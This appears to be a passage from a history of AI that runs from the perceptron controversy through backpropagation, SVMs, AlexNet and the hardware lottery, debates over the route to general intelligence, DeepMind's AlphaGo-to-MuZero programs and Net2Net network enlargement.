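Support for neural networks collapsed around the time the book was published. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that Minsky and Papert began circulating drafts in about 1965, while their laboratory at MIT was competing with perceptron projects for money. Rosenblatt lost his funding and had trouble publishing. He died in 1971. A few researchers, including Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen, kept working on networks.

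In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert, who co-wrote *Perceptrons*, admits that there was "some hostility" behind the research and that readers took the book to prove more than it did. He also notes that more than half of it is about what perceptrons can do. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran calls the outcome the closure of a controversy, after which the losing side finds it increasingly hard to make its case seem plausible. In a later article, he attributes the official verdict to the growing authority of symbolic AI, the approach behind GPS and expert systems. Its proponents by then controlled much of the field's money.

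These accounts explain why researchers took a proof about one class of machines to apply to all neural networks. But researchers also had technical reasons for doubt. Symbolic programs could already prove theorems, while perceptrons needed a great deal of calculation to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. Nobody had a generally effective way to train hidden units. Rosenblatt had studied multilayer networks and ways of passing errors back through them, but he did not have the method that later made such networks useful.

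### Backpropagation

When a network with a hidden layer makes a mistake, it is not obvious which hidden units were responsible. *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented a procedure for working this out. Other researchers had found versions of it earlier, but this paper made it widely known.

The procedure needs units whose output changes smoothly. With a hard threshold, a tiny change to a weight usually changes nothing, so there is no indication of which way to adjust it. A common replacement gives an output of s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the weighted sum of the inputs. Its slope is s(1 − s). For a network with one hidden layer, one step of training goes as follows:

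1. The network calculates the hidden outputs hⱼ and then its final output y. If the correct answer is t, the error is E = (y − t)²/2.
2. The procedure calculates how fast the error changes with the output unit's weighted sum, which is d = (y − t)y(1 − y).
3. It passes this value back along each connection. For a hidden unit with weight vⱼ to the output, the result is dⱼ = d vⱼ hⱼ(1 − hⱼ).
4. It changes each weight in proportion to the signal entering the connection, multiplied by the d-value of the unit at the other end, in the direction that reduces the error.

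If the output is 0.8 and should be 0, then d = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If a hidden unit has an output of 0.5 and a weight of 2 to the output unit, its d is 0.128 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.064. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an input of 1, the procedure lowers the weight on that input by 0.032. One backward pass gives the correction for every weight, whereas testing the weights one at a time would take a run of the network for each.

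In Rosenblatt's perceptron, chance determined what the association units detected. Rumelhart and colleagues emphasised that backpropagation trains hidden units to represent useful features of the task. One network learned XOR this way, but it needed 2,232 training steps to learn four cases. Papert asked whether people should be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. He wanted a theory of which tasks would be easy or hard for such networks. The XOR result neither provided that theory nor gave evidence that large networks would learn difficult tasks in a reasonable time.

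### Support vector machines

Neural networks were popular again by the end of the 1980s. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train networks that read handwritten digits, and banks later used such networks to read cheques. But during the 1990s many researchers moved to support vector machines, which Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues developed, also at Bell Labs.

A support vector machine also separates two classes by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. Its boundary is the one that separates the training examples with the widest gap on each side, though a modified version allows some errors. A function called a kernel, which measures the similarity of two examples, makes it possible to use a very large number of features without listing them. For example, a digit image of 28 by 28 points contains more than 15 billion groups of four points, and a polynomial kernel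 can include all of them with one short calculation for each pair of images.

For black-and-white images, a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel of degree k computes the same kind of function as a perceptron of order k, so it cannot recognise connectedness on a large retina unless k is also large. The theorem that had helped to discredit perceptrons therefore applied to some versions of the method that displaced neural networks. Those versions were still useful for reading digits, which does not require a general test of connectedness.

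Support vector machines won mainly for reasons other than accuracy. When LeCun and colleagues compared methods on handwritten digits in 1998, their best combination of neural networks had an error of 0.7%, and the best support vector machine 0.8%. But training a support vector machine reliably finds the single best solution, while training a neural network can produce different weights each time. Support vector machines also had fewer settings to choose, and researchers had a better theory of why a wide gap between classes should help with new examples. These advantages were important when most datasets were small.

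Networks with many layers were also hard to train. The slope of the smooth unit described above is never more than 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies by this slope at each layer. After ten layers, the slopes alone can reduce the correction to less than a millionth of its original size. Large weights can offset this, but they can also make the corrections far too large.

### AlexNet

By the late 2000s, computer vision researchers usually gave a support vector machine features that experts had designed by hand. One such feature, SIFT, described a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changed. A method such as the Fisher vector then summarised thousands of these descriptions in one long list of numbers for the support vector machine.

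Researchers could compare such systems on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began publishing in 2009. Its annual contest used 1,000 categories and counted an error when the correct label was not among a system's five guesses. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won with a neural network, AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features.

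The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of ImageNet photographs. Without these two, the error was 16.4%, and with a single network it was about 18%. Extra data and averaging therefore account for well under half of the lead over the runner-up.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights and five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a unit that learns to detect an edge in one place can detect it elsewhere. The table gives the main ingredients and their dates.

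| Ingredient | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | Kunihiko Fukushima's network of 1980, a type that LeCun trained with backpropagation in 1989 |
| Backpropagation | Widely used since 1986 |
| Units that output z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so their slope does not shrink the correction | An old idea that became common only around 2010 |
| Dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers during training | Introduced by Hinton's group in 2012 |
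| More than a million labelled photographs | ImageNet |
| Two graphics processors, which trained the network in five to six days | Consumer hardware for video games |

AlexNet's builders discarded SIFT, Fisher vectors and the separate classifier, and had the network learn its own features directly from the image. They kept the general architecture and training method of the 1980s but started training from random weights, so in the strict sense they did not extend an older system. As with GPS and Soar, it was mostly the ideas that survived. AlexNet's last layer still takes a weighted vote, as the perceptron did, but over features that the earlier layers have learned.

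People who called the perceptron a dead end in 1969 were right about Rosenblatt's one-layer design but wrong about neural networks in general. Minsky and Papert had also argued that learning at a useful rate requires "significant prior structure". AlexNet is consistent with this. It needed much less hand-built knowledge than its rivals, but it still relied on convolution, which builds an assumption about images into the network before training.

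The result also counts against Olazaran's claim that one side's technical superiority cannot explain why it wins a dispute. Olazaran argues that people decide what counts as superior while settling the dispute. In this case, both sides had accepted the test in advance, and most vision researchers moved to neural networks within a few years of the result.

### The hardware lottery

The main ideas in AlexNet were more than two decades old when it succeeded. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) blames much of the delay on the computers researchers had. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

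Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors were designed to carry out varied instructions largely one after another, and spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. Graphics processors can do many simple calculations at once, as video games require, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker compares a 2012 Google experiment, which used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, with one a year later that did the same task using two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

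Software had a similar influence. The languages most AI researchers used until the 1990s, LISP and Prolog, were well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Several special-purpose computers of the 1980s were also designed for logic. Companies that built chips for neural networks had too few customers to keep improving them.

Slow computers do little to explain the limits proved in 1969. A one-layer perceptron whose detectors each covered only a small region of an image could not tell whether a figure was connected, however fast the computer. Networks with hidden layers needed a training method as well as more speed.

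The argument is much stronger for the years after 1986, when backpropagation and convolutional networks already existed. If AlexNet's two graphics processors were twenty times as fast as an ordinary processor, its six days of training would have taken four months on the ordinary one. A determined group could have waited that long once, but not for each of the many trials needed to find a good design. Hooker goes too far when she writes that training networks with several layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible", since LeCun's group had done it with small networks.

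Data and training methods changed at the same time as hardware. ImageNet provided far more labelled photographs than earlier collections, and the new units and dropout made a large network easier to train. The additional data also put some rival methods at a disadvantage. A support vector machine that stored its kernel's result for every pair of 1.2 million photographs would need to hold 1.44 trillion numbers, although simpler versions avoid this. Nobody ran an experiment that would separate these causes, such as giving researchers in 1990 the computers of 2012 but only the data of 1990. Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to test. The case supports the claim that unsuitable machines delayed neural networks, but not the claim that hardware alone decided the outcome.

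The same problem can now affect possible replacements for standard neural networks. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that companies had optimised for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that chips built for the transformer could put other ways of generating text at a disadvantage. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms for future chips and so creating demand for them. But according to Hooker, a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so a new AI design may have to show good results on unsuitable chips before anyone builds better ones for it.

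## Whether general intelligence is a different kind of design, 2002 to 2021

In the early 2000s, when most AI researchers worked on narrow applications, a few set out to design a general system directly. The entrepreneur Peter Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, described general intelligence as the ability to learn anything. He wanted to build a system that would acquire knowledge and skills on its own and improve its own thinking. He wrote the paper for a book then announced as *Real AI*, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2005 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. The field took its present name from that title, though the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, as *Generative AI vs. AGI* acknowledges.

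Voss's plan was based on the assumption that specialised programs would not grow into a general one. Over the next two decades, other researchers defended that assumption, rejected it or argued that the question was badly posed.

### The core AGI hypothesis and cognitive synergy

In 2014 Goertzel gave the name "core AGI hypothesis" to the assumption that building and studying systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from building and studying narrower ones. Most people at the AGI conferences, which began in 2006, based their work on some version of it. Many who came to the subject after the success of deep neural networks expected to reach AGI by improving those networks step by step.

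The hypothesis does not specify the difference, so on its own it rules out very little. Goertzel's main candidate was cognitive synergy, the idea that general intelligence depends on several components that help one another. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) presents this as a possible principle for any general intelligence that runs on limited computing power, whether or not it resembles a human mind.

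Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, explained the idea with an imaginary system that needs ten components. With all ten, it has human-level intelligence. With eight, it is badly impaired, and with six or seven, it can hardly do anything. They added that no theorist had such a list, and that many different sets of components would probably work.

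If each of a system's ten components contributed a tenth of its ability, eight components would give 80% of it. But if each missing component halved the system's ability, eight would give 25% and five about 3%. In the second case, builders would see little improvement for most of the project and a great deal near the end.

Goertzel and Wigmore then added a stronger claim, which they called "tricky cognitive synergy". They supposed that for any single task, some simple specialised program will do better than an unfinished general system. A component that has to cooperate with many others is more complicated than one that works alone. They had found this in OpenCog, Goertzel's project, where preparing a process for close integration with the rest took extra work.

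If they were right, tests of partial progress would favour the wrong systems. One proposed test, from the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is to enter an ordinary American house and make coffee. Another is to learn an unfamiliar video game. Some researchers thought that only a system well on the way to AGI could pass such tests, while others expected somebody to find a trick for passing them. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) also considered measures of partial progress problematic, though he thought a finished AGI, such as a robot that graduates from university, might be fairly easy to recognise.

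This argument makes unfinished projects too hard to criticise. An incomplete AGI and a dead end would both produce poor results, so a funder could not tell from the results which one he was paying for. Lenat defended Cyc in a similar way, by saying that the collection was still too small. Goertzel and Wigmore admitted that they had proved nothing and wrote that they would welcome a good test. In the discussion below their post, Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, suggested asking for a history of how a system had learned each skill. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the finished skills and have the system reveal them gradually.

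The comparison with the brain only partly supports the hypothesis. Goertzel and Wigmore suggested that two-thirds of an AGI might be of as little use as two-thirds of a human brain. Tom Michael, a commenter who assessed people with brain injuries, agreed that planning and working memory depend on several areas working together, but noted that damage to one small area can cause a rare and quite specific symptom.

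Eren Kurshan later reached a similar view from computer engineering in *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach* (2023). She argued that developers were expanding narrow AI in the hope of eventually covering every ability, while neglecting the design of the whole system. She warned that subsystems built separately, such as those for vision or movement, might need a complete redesign before they could work together, in which case builders could not keep them even as components. She did not test this possibility with an experiment.

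By 2023, Goertzel was calling language models "closed-scope" systems. He considered them narrow, but thought people often fail to notice because their scope is so wide compared with any one person's knowledge. He concluded that improving them step by step was not a practical way to build human-level AGI, though they might form a large part of such a system. In 2015 he had written that nobody had achieved complex language processing with a purely "subsymbolic" system, such as a neural network, and he conceded that this was no longer true.

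Calling language models narrow keeps them from counting against the theory of tricky cognitive synergy. A partly built AGI that outperformed specialised programs on many tasks would be evidence against the theory, but a narrow system with a very wide scope would not. The classification therefore needs an independent test. Goertzel's account suggests testing whether such a system can deal with situations unlike any in its training material.

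### Accumulation and services

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, expected narrow systems to become general gradually. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he pointed to the specialised programs already in use throughout the economy, which he thought would take on wider tasks as faster computers and detailed studies of the brain gave their builders better tools. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in a text conversation. He expected the "singularity", a period of extremely rapid technological change, in about 2045.

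Kurzweil's date for the singularity rests largely on hardware trends and a guess about how much computation would be enough to transform society. Researchers can use such trends to estimate how much computation they will be able to afford, but not to work out what program to run. Kurzweil relied on brain research for that. He also needed separate programs to combine, which had been the difficulty with MYCIN and similar systems. A growing collection of narrow systems is no more general than its members unless something can choose between them and use the results of one in another.

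Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, saw the same problem. He proposed judging human-level AI by whether it could do most paid jobs, but he recommended building a single system with modest built-in abilities that people could teach, rather than automating those jobs one at a time.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that a collection of specialised systems could be general after all. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services". A service does a bounded job with limited time and resources, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services develop other services, and Drexler located general capability there. Suppose a museum wants to read letters in a script that no existing service can handle. The work might go like this:

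1. One service finds out what the museum needs and divides the job into parts.
2. Another collects samples of the script and trains a model on them.
3. A third tests the model on pages it has not seen.
4. The finished model joins the collection, where later customers can use it.

The collection has now gained a new ability, although the model that reads the letters will never learn anything else. Drexler considered this a natural extension of existing AI research practice, which had separate stages of design, training and testing. He was mainly answering AI safety writers who assumed that very capable AI would be a single agent with its own goals.

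Drexler's account is strongest for work that customers can specify in advance, such as translating a letter. Its weak point is the division of labour among services. Someone running a company, for example, has to notice that a customer's complaint bears on a decision about a supplier. If people must foresee such connections and arrange for services to exchange the right information, they are still supplying some of the generality. If a service can do this for itself across most subjects, it begins to look like the general system Drexler thought unnecessary.

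### Known methods and more computing power

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who researched how to make AI systems do what people intend, asked his colleagues to take "prosaic AGI" seriously. By this he meant an AGI that could replicate human behaviour but involved no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Its builders might use a much larger-scale version of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward.

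Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He argued that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required an understanding of thought. He also thought that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way to build an AGI could easily have given this family of methods a 10% to 20% chance. His purpose did not require a high probability, because if prosaic AGI was possible at all, researchers already knew enough about it to start working on making it safe.

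This was a much weaker claim than Kurzweil's, and it concerned methods, not existing systems. Christiano could be right even if builders discarded every set of weights between 2016 and the first AGI. The phrase "qualitatively new ideas" is also ambiguous. The transformer, which appeared about seven months after he wrote, was a new architecture, so someone who thinks AGI needs new designs could count it as evidence, but it did not come with a new theory of intelligence.

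Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, he argued, but the improvement levels off, and methods that make better use of growing computing power overtake these systems. He identified two such methods, search and learning. One of his examples was speech recognition in the 1970s, when statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. He described similar patterns in chess, Go and computer vision.

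Stockfish's change to a learned evaluation and AlexNet's victory in the ImageNet contest fit the pattern. But Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days that people had designed the convolutional layers in networks like AlexNet. People were now using their ingenuity to design networks and collect data instead of writing features. Sutton's argument is therefore more convincing as advice to build less into a system than as a claim that almost nothing needs to be built in.

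The winning systems that Sutton cites in chess, Go, speech and vision were also all narrow. They show how to make a system stronger at a given task, but not that the same methods make a system general. Sutton does not argue in the essay for keeping any particular broad system, and he later criticised language models.

### Marcus and Mitchell on what is missing

Gary Marcus, a psychologist, thought that more data and computation would leave important gaps. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he listed ten limits of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He argued that such networks needed too much data, transferred little of what they learned to new situations, had no natural way to represent nested structures, and tended to learn correlations rather than causes.

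To illustrate the need for data, Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears the definition can immediately say whether she has one, but a network of the kind he was discussing would have needed many labelled examples.

Marcus illustrated the problem of transfer with Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Deep learning systems had played it very well. Researchers at Vicarious then made small changes to the game, such as moving the paddle to a different height or adding a wall in the middle of the screen, and a network that had mastered the original did badly. He inferred that the network had never learned what a paddle or a wall was, only what to do in situations much like those it had seen.

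Marcus wanted researchers to keep deep learning as one component and combine it with the explicit symbols and rules of earlier AI. The Breakout result, however, shows only that one training procedure on one game produced a brittle player. Concluding from this that every network will be brittle is the kind of step Papert had complained about in Dreyfus's argument. A language model can now use Marcus's definition of "schmister" after reading it once, but only because it has already been trained on far more text than anybody could read. His complaint about the quantity of data therefore holds up better than his complaint about definitions.

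Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, attacked the idea of gradual progress more directly in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of her four fallacies is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People had described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general AI, much as Simon's generation had described its own programs. Mitchell repeated Dreyfus's objection to such first steps and named common sense as the obstacle.

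The other fallacies help explain why people overestimate a system's breadth. They assume that a task hard for people is hard for machines too. Researchers at DeepMind had called Go one of the most challenging domains, but Mitchell, following Marcus, pointed out that charades would be far harder for an AI system, even though children can play it. People also describe programs with words such as "read" and "understand", and then expect the programs to have the abilities those words imply in a person. Finally, they assume that intelligence is separate from the body.

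*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes a similar position. It points out that predictions of exponential growth in intelligence require a way to rank all intelligences in a single order. Without such a ranking, a graph of that growth would have no quantity to plot on its vertical axis, and it would be hard to say that a system is halfway to AGI.

But the absence of a single scale does not rule out extending narrow systems into general ones. Mitchell's case depends on the claim that adding to present systems cannot give them common sense, which she gave reasons to believe but did not prove.

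### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers were measuring the wrong thing. A developer can give a program almost any amount of skill at a task by writing enough rules or supplying enough training data. The skill then reflects the developer's effort. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. His definition uses these quantities:

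- *Skill* is how well the system performs after learning.
- *Priors* are the part of the solution that the system had before it started.
- *Experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution that it could not get by simply mastering the training situations.

With averages and weights left out, a task adds the following to a system's score:

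skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose that two programs learn a new card game and eventually win equally often against the same opponents. One unit is the amount of information in the shortest solution, and both programs start with 0.2 units. The first learns from everything it sees and needs only 0.8 units of experience. The second misses or forgets most of what it sees, so it needs the same kind of information repeatedly, 3.8 units in all. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and skill counts as 1, the first program scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.125. By this measure, the first is four times as intelligent, even though both play equally well.

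An earlier definition would not separate them in this way. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the average reward a system can earn across all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. Their measure counts what a system achieves and deducts nothing for what its builders put in.

Chollet's definition has practical difficulties. It relies on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no general procedure can calculate. It also requires an estimate of what a system started with, which for people would include whatever evolution provided. And a company that wants its accounts done may not care how much training the software needed until the accounting rules change and the software has to learn the new ones.

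Chollet published a set of puzzles, ARC, as a rough substitute for the exact measure. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The puzzles rely on a small stock of basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object, so that differences in prior knowledge should matter less. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that every puzzle has the same underlying structure, in which the solver combines operations from a small set. A program could become good at that and still be unable to solve a problem for which nobody has supplied the operations.

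### Predictions about broad systems

These writers' positions lead to different expectations about a system that is already competent at many tasks, though none of the writers was describing a single system that later researchers could examine.

| Position | What to expect of a broad system | What would count against the position |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's core hypothesis | More work widens its range, but it still fails in situations unlike its training | Step-by-step improvement produces strong generalisation far outside the training material |
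| Cognitive synergy, in the "tricky" form | If it is an unfinished AGI, specialised programs beat it at each task | An incomplete general system beats the specialists at many tasks |
| Kurzweil | It keeps gaining abilities as hardware and tools improve | Its range stops growing although computing power does not |
| Drexler | It works as one service among many, and new services supply most new abilities | One model does better than a collection of services, even at work that customers can specify in advance |
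| Christiano | Known methods on a larger scale may be enough to close its gaps | A gap remains until somebody finds a new principle of intelligence |
| Sutton | Learning and search overtake the parts that people designed by hand | Hand-built knowledge keeps its advantage as computing power grows |
| Marcus | It does well near its training data and fails after small changes, unless it also uses explicit symbols | A network without such symbols applies rules reliably in new settings |
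| Mitchell | It combines high test scores with failures of common sense | Its common sense improves steadily along with its scores |
| Chollet | Its breadth comes mostly from the quantity of training, and it learns unfamiliar tasks slowly | It learns simple but unfamiliar tasks from a few examples |

Chollet later made the last prediction more specific. In his textbook Deep Learning with Python, he writes that whether a language model can solve a problem depends on how familiar the problem is, regardless of its complexity.

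Some of these positions are compatible. A language model could gain abilities for years, as Kurzweil would expect, and remain a slow learner by Chollet's measure. Builders could also reach AGI with known methods, as Christiano thought possible, after replacing every earlier broad system. Better scores on familiar tasks are therefore weak evidence for any of these positions without a record of how much training the improvement took and which parts of the system its builders changed.

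## Game-playing systems rebuilt part by part, 2015 to 2020

Between 2015 and 2020 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built four game-playing programs: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Its researchers kept much of the design from one program to the next but trained new weights from scratch each time. OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, instead spent ten months training one network to play the video game Dota 2, and carried over the trained weights whenever it changed the network's size, its inputs or the game itself. Both teams recorded what they kept and what they replaced, so their programs provide unusually good evidence of the drawbacks of each approach.

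### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, and nobody had found a good formula for judging who is ahead. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used one neural network, the policy network, to suggest moves and another, the value network, to estimate who would win.

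AlphaGo used both networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations a little at a time. Each round of the search has three steps:

1. The program starts from the current position and follows moves it has already explored. At each point it picks the move with the highest sum of average value so far and a bonus for exploration.
2. When it reaches a position it has not yet explored, it adds the position to the tree and estimates who is winning there.
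3. It uses that estimate to update the average value of every move on the path.

After many rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often. In the later programs, the bonus is about 1.25 × P × √N ÷ (1 + n), where P is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of times the search has tried the move. If N is 100, a move with an average value of 0.55, a P of 0.2 and 60 tries scores 0.55 + 0.04 = 0.59. A move with an average value of 0.50, a P of 0.3 and 10 tries scores 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84, so the search tries it next.

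The first AlphaGo relied on a good deal of human knowledge. Its policy network learned from human experts' games before it learned from playing itself. Both networks received features that programmers had designed for Go, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones. In step 2, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a playout, a fast, partly random game played to the end. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

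For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind removed the human games, the hand-made features and the playouts. It also merged the two networks into one with two outputs. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) explains that the program had only the rules and learned by playing itself. This works because the search chooses better moves than the network does alone, so its choices can serve as training examples. If the search spreads its tries over the moves in proportions π and the game ends with result z (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training reduces the error

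(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where v is the network's estimate of the result and p its probabilities for the moves. A further term discourages large weights. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo 100–0 after three days of training. Part of the improvement came from changes to the network design rather than from training without human games. In DeepMind's tests, using a newer architecture and merging the policy and value networks each added around 600 Elo points.

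### AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some facts about Go. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change what a Go position means, so each position provided eight training examples. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes a system, AlphaZero, that doesn't use symmetry. Its network also predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning, to account for draws. AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new version of its network only if that version won at least 55% of its games against the previous best, while AlphaZero continually updated a single network. Its developers used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, apart from the amount of random noise that made it try unusual moves.

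They kept the tree search, the general design of the network and the method of learning from self-play, but trained a separate network for each game from random weights. The table gives the results of 100-game matches.

| Game | Self-play games in training | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 28, 72, 0 |
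| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60, 0, 40 |

The training times are short only because DeepMind used so many machines. It generated the games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, so the chess training, which took nine hours, would have taken about five years on one chip. In Go, the opponent was a weaker version of AlphaGo Zero, and DeepMind had trained the strongest version for much longer.

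The chess result amounts to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed minute for each move, so it could not spend more time on difficult positions. DeepMind later reported a 1,000-game match under better conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

In AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues replaced both the alpha-beta search and the hand-written evaluation used by Stockfish. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues thought this cast doubt on the belief that alpha-beta was the better search for chess. But in 2020 Stockfish successfully switched to a learned evaluation and kept alpha-beta, so AlphaZero's victory did not show that both parts of the older design had to be replaced.

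*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. As with AlphaGo, this is true of the method but not of the weights. The chess network took in 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares and chose among 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network took in 17 grids of 19 by 19 points and chose among 362, so neither network's weights could be used directly for the other game. AlphaZero also needed tens of millions of practice games to learn each new game, which makes it a slow learner by Chollet's measure.

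### MuZero

AlphaZero needed a program that knew the rules. The search used it to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. This is no obstacle in chess, but outside games there is often no exact set of rules to supply. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three uses with a model that MuZero learned for itself. The model has three parts:

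- The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers.
- The second takes that list and a possible action, and produces a new list and a predicted reward.
- The third takes any such list and predicts the best actions and the eventual result.

MuZero looks three moves ahead by running the second part three times, without having to produce a picture of the future board. Training requires only that the lists lead to accurate predictions of actions, results and rewards, so they can leave out anything irrelevant to those predictions.

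MuZero still depended partly on the rules. The game environment applied them and supplied the results, and MuZero received a list of legal moves for its current position. But it had to learn what would follow from those moves.

MuZero's developers started with AlphaZero's network design and search settings, reduced the main stack of layers from 20 blocks to 16, and trained new weights for each game. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go. The developers also tested MuZero on 57 video games for the Atari 2600 console, which AlphaZero could not have played without a simulator and changes to its search. On a scale where random play counts as 0% and a human tester as 100%, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best previous program. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games.

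MuZero trained for 12 hours on each Atari game and R2D2 for five days, but MuZero's 12 hours included 20 billion frames of play, or more than ten years at the console's 60 frames a second. A version designed to make better use of its experience reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. Search also helped less in Atari than in Go. Atari scores stopped improving after about 100 rounds of search, probably because the learned model was less accurate for Atari.

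Removing the rules therefore did little to improve MuZero's play at board games, but it let the same method work on more kinds of problem. EMYCIN's builders had similarly gained breadth by removing MYCIN's medical knowledge. People still had to write new rules for EMYCIN and train new weights for MuZero for each subject.

The series also fits Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", although MuZero's developers kept AlphaZero's convolutional layers, which suited the grid of a game board.

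### Enlarging a network without changing what it does

Training new weights takes a lot of computation, so engineers have looked for ways to change a network's design while keeping what it has learned. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) starts a larger network with weights that make it compute the same function as a trained smaller one. Further training can then improve on the smaller network's performance.

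Suppose a hidden unit has an output of 0.5 and passes it to the next layer through a weight of 0.8, so it contributes 0.4. To add a unit, the method copies this one, including its incoming weights. Both copies have an output of 0.5. If each has an outgoing weight of 0.4, they contribute 0.2 each, or 0.4 together, as before. The combined contribution matches the original unit's for every input, because the copies always have the same output.

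If the copies stayed identical, backpropagation would usually give them identical corrections, and the additional unit would never learn anything new. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the copied weights, unless training already includes enough randomness to separate them. With the noise, the new network's output only approximately matches the old one's.

A second method adds a layer. Each unit in the new layer has a weight of 1 from the matching unit below and 0 from all the others, so it passes the signal on unchanged. This works for units that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, since applying that rule twice gives the same result as applying it once. It fails for the older sigmoid unit, which would turn a signal of 0.5 into about 0.62.

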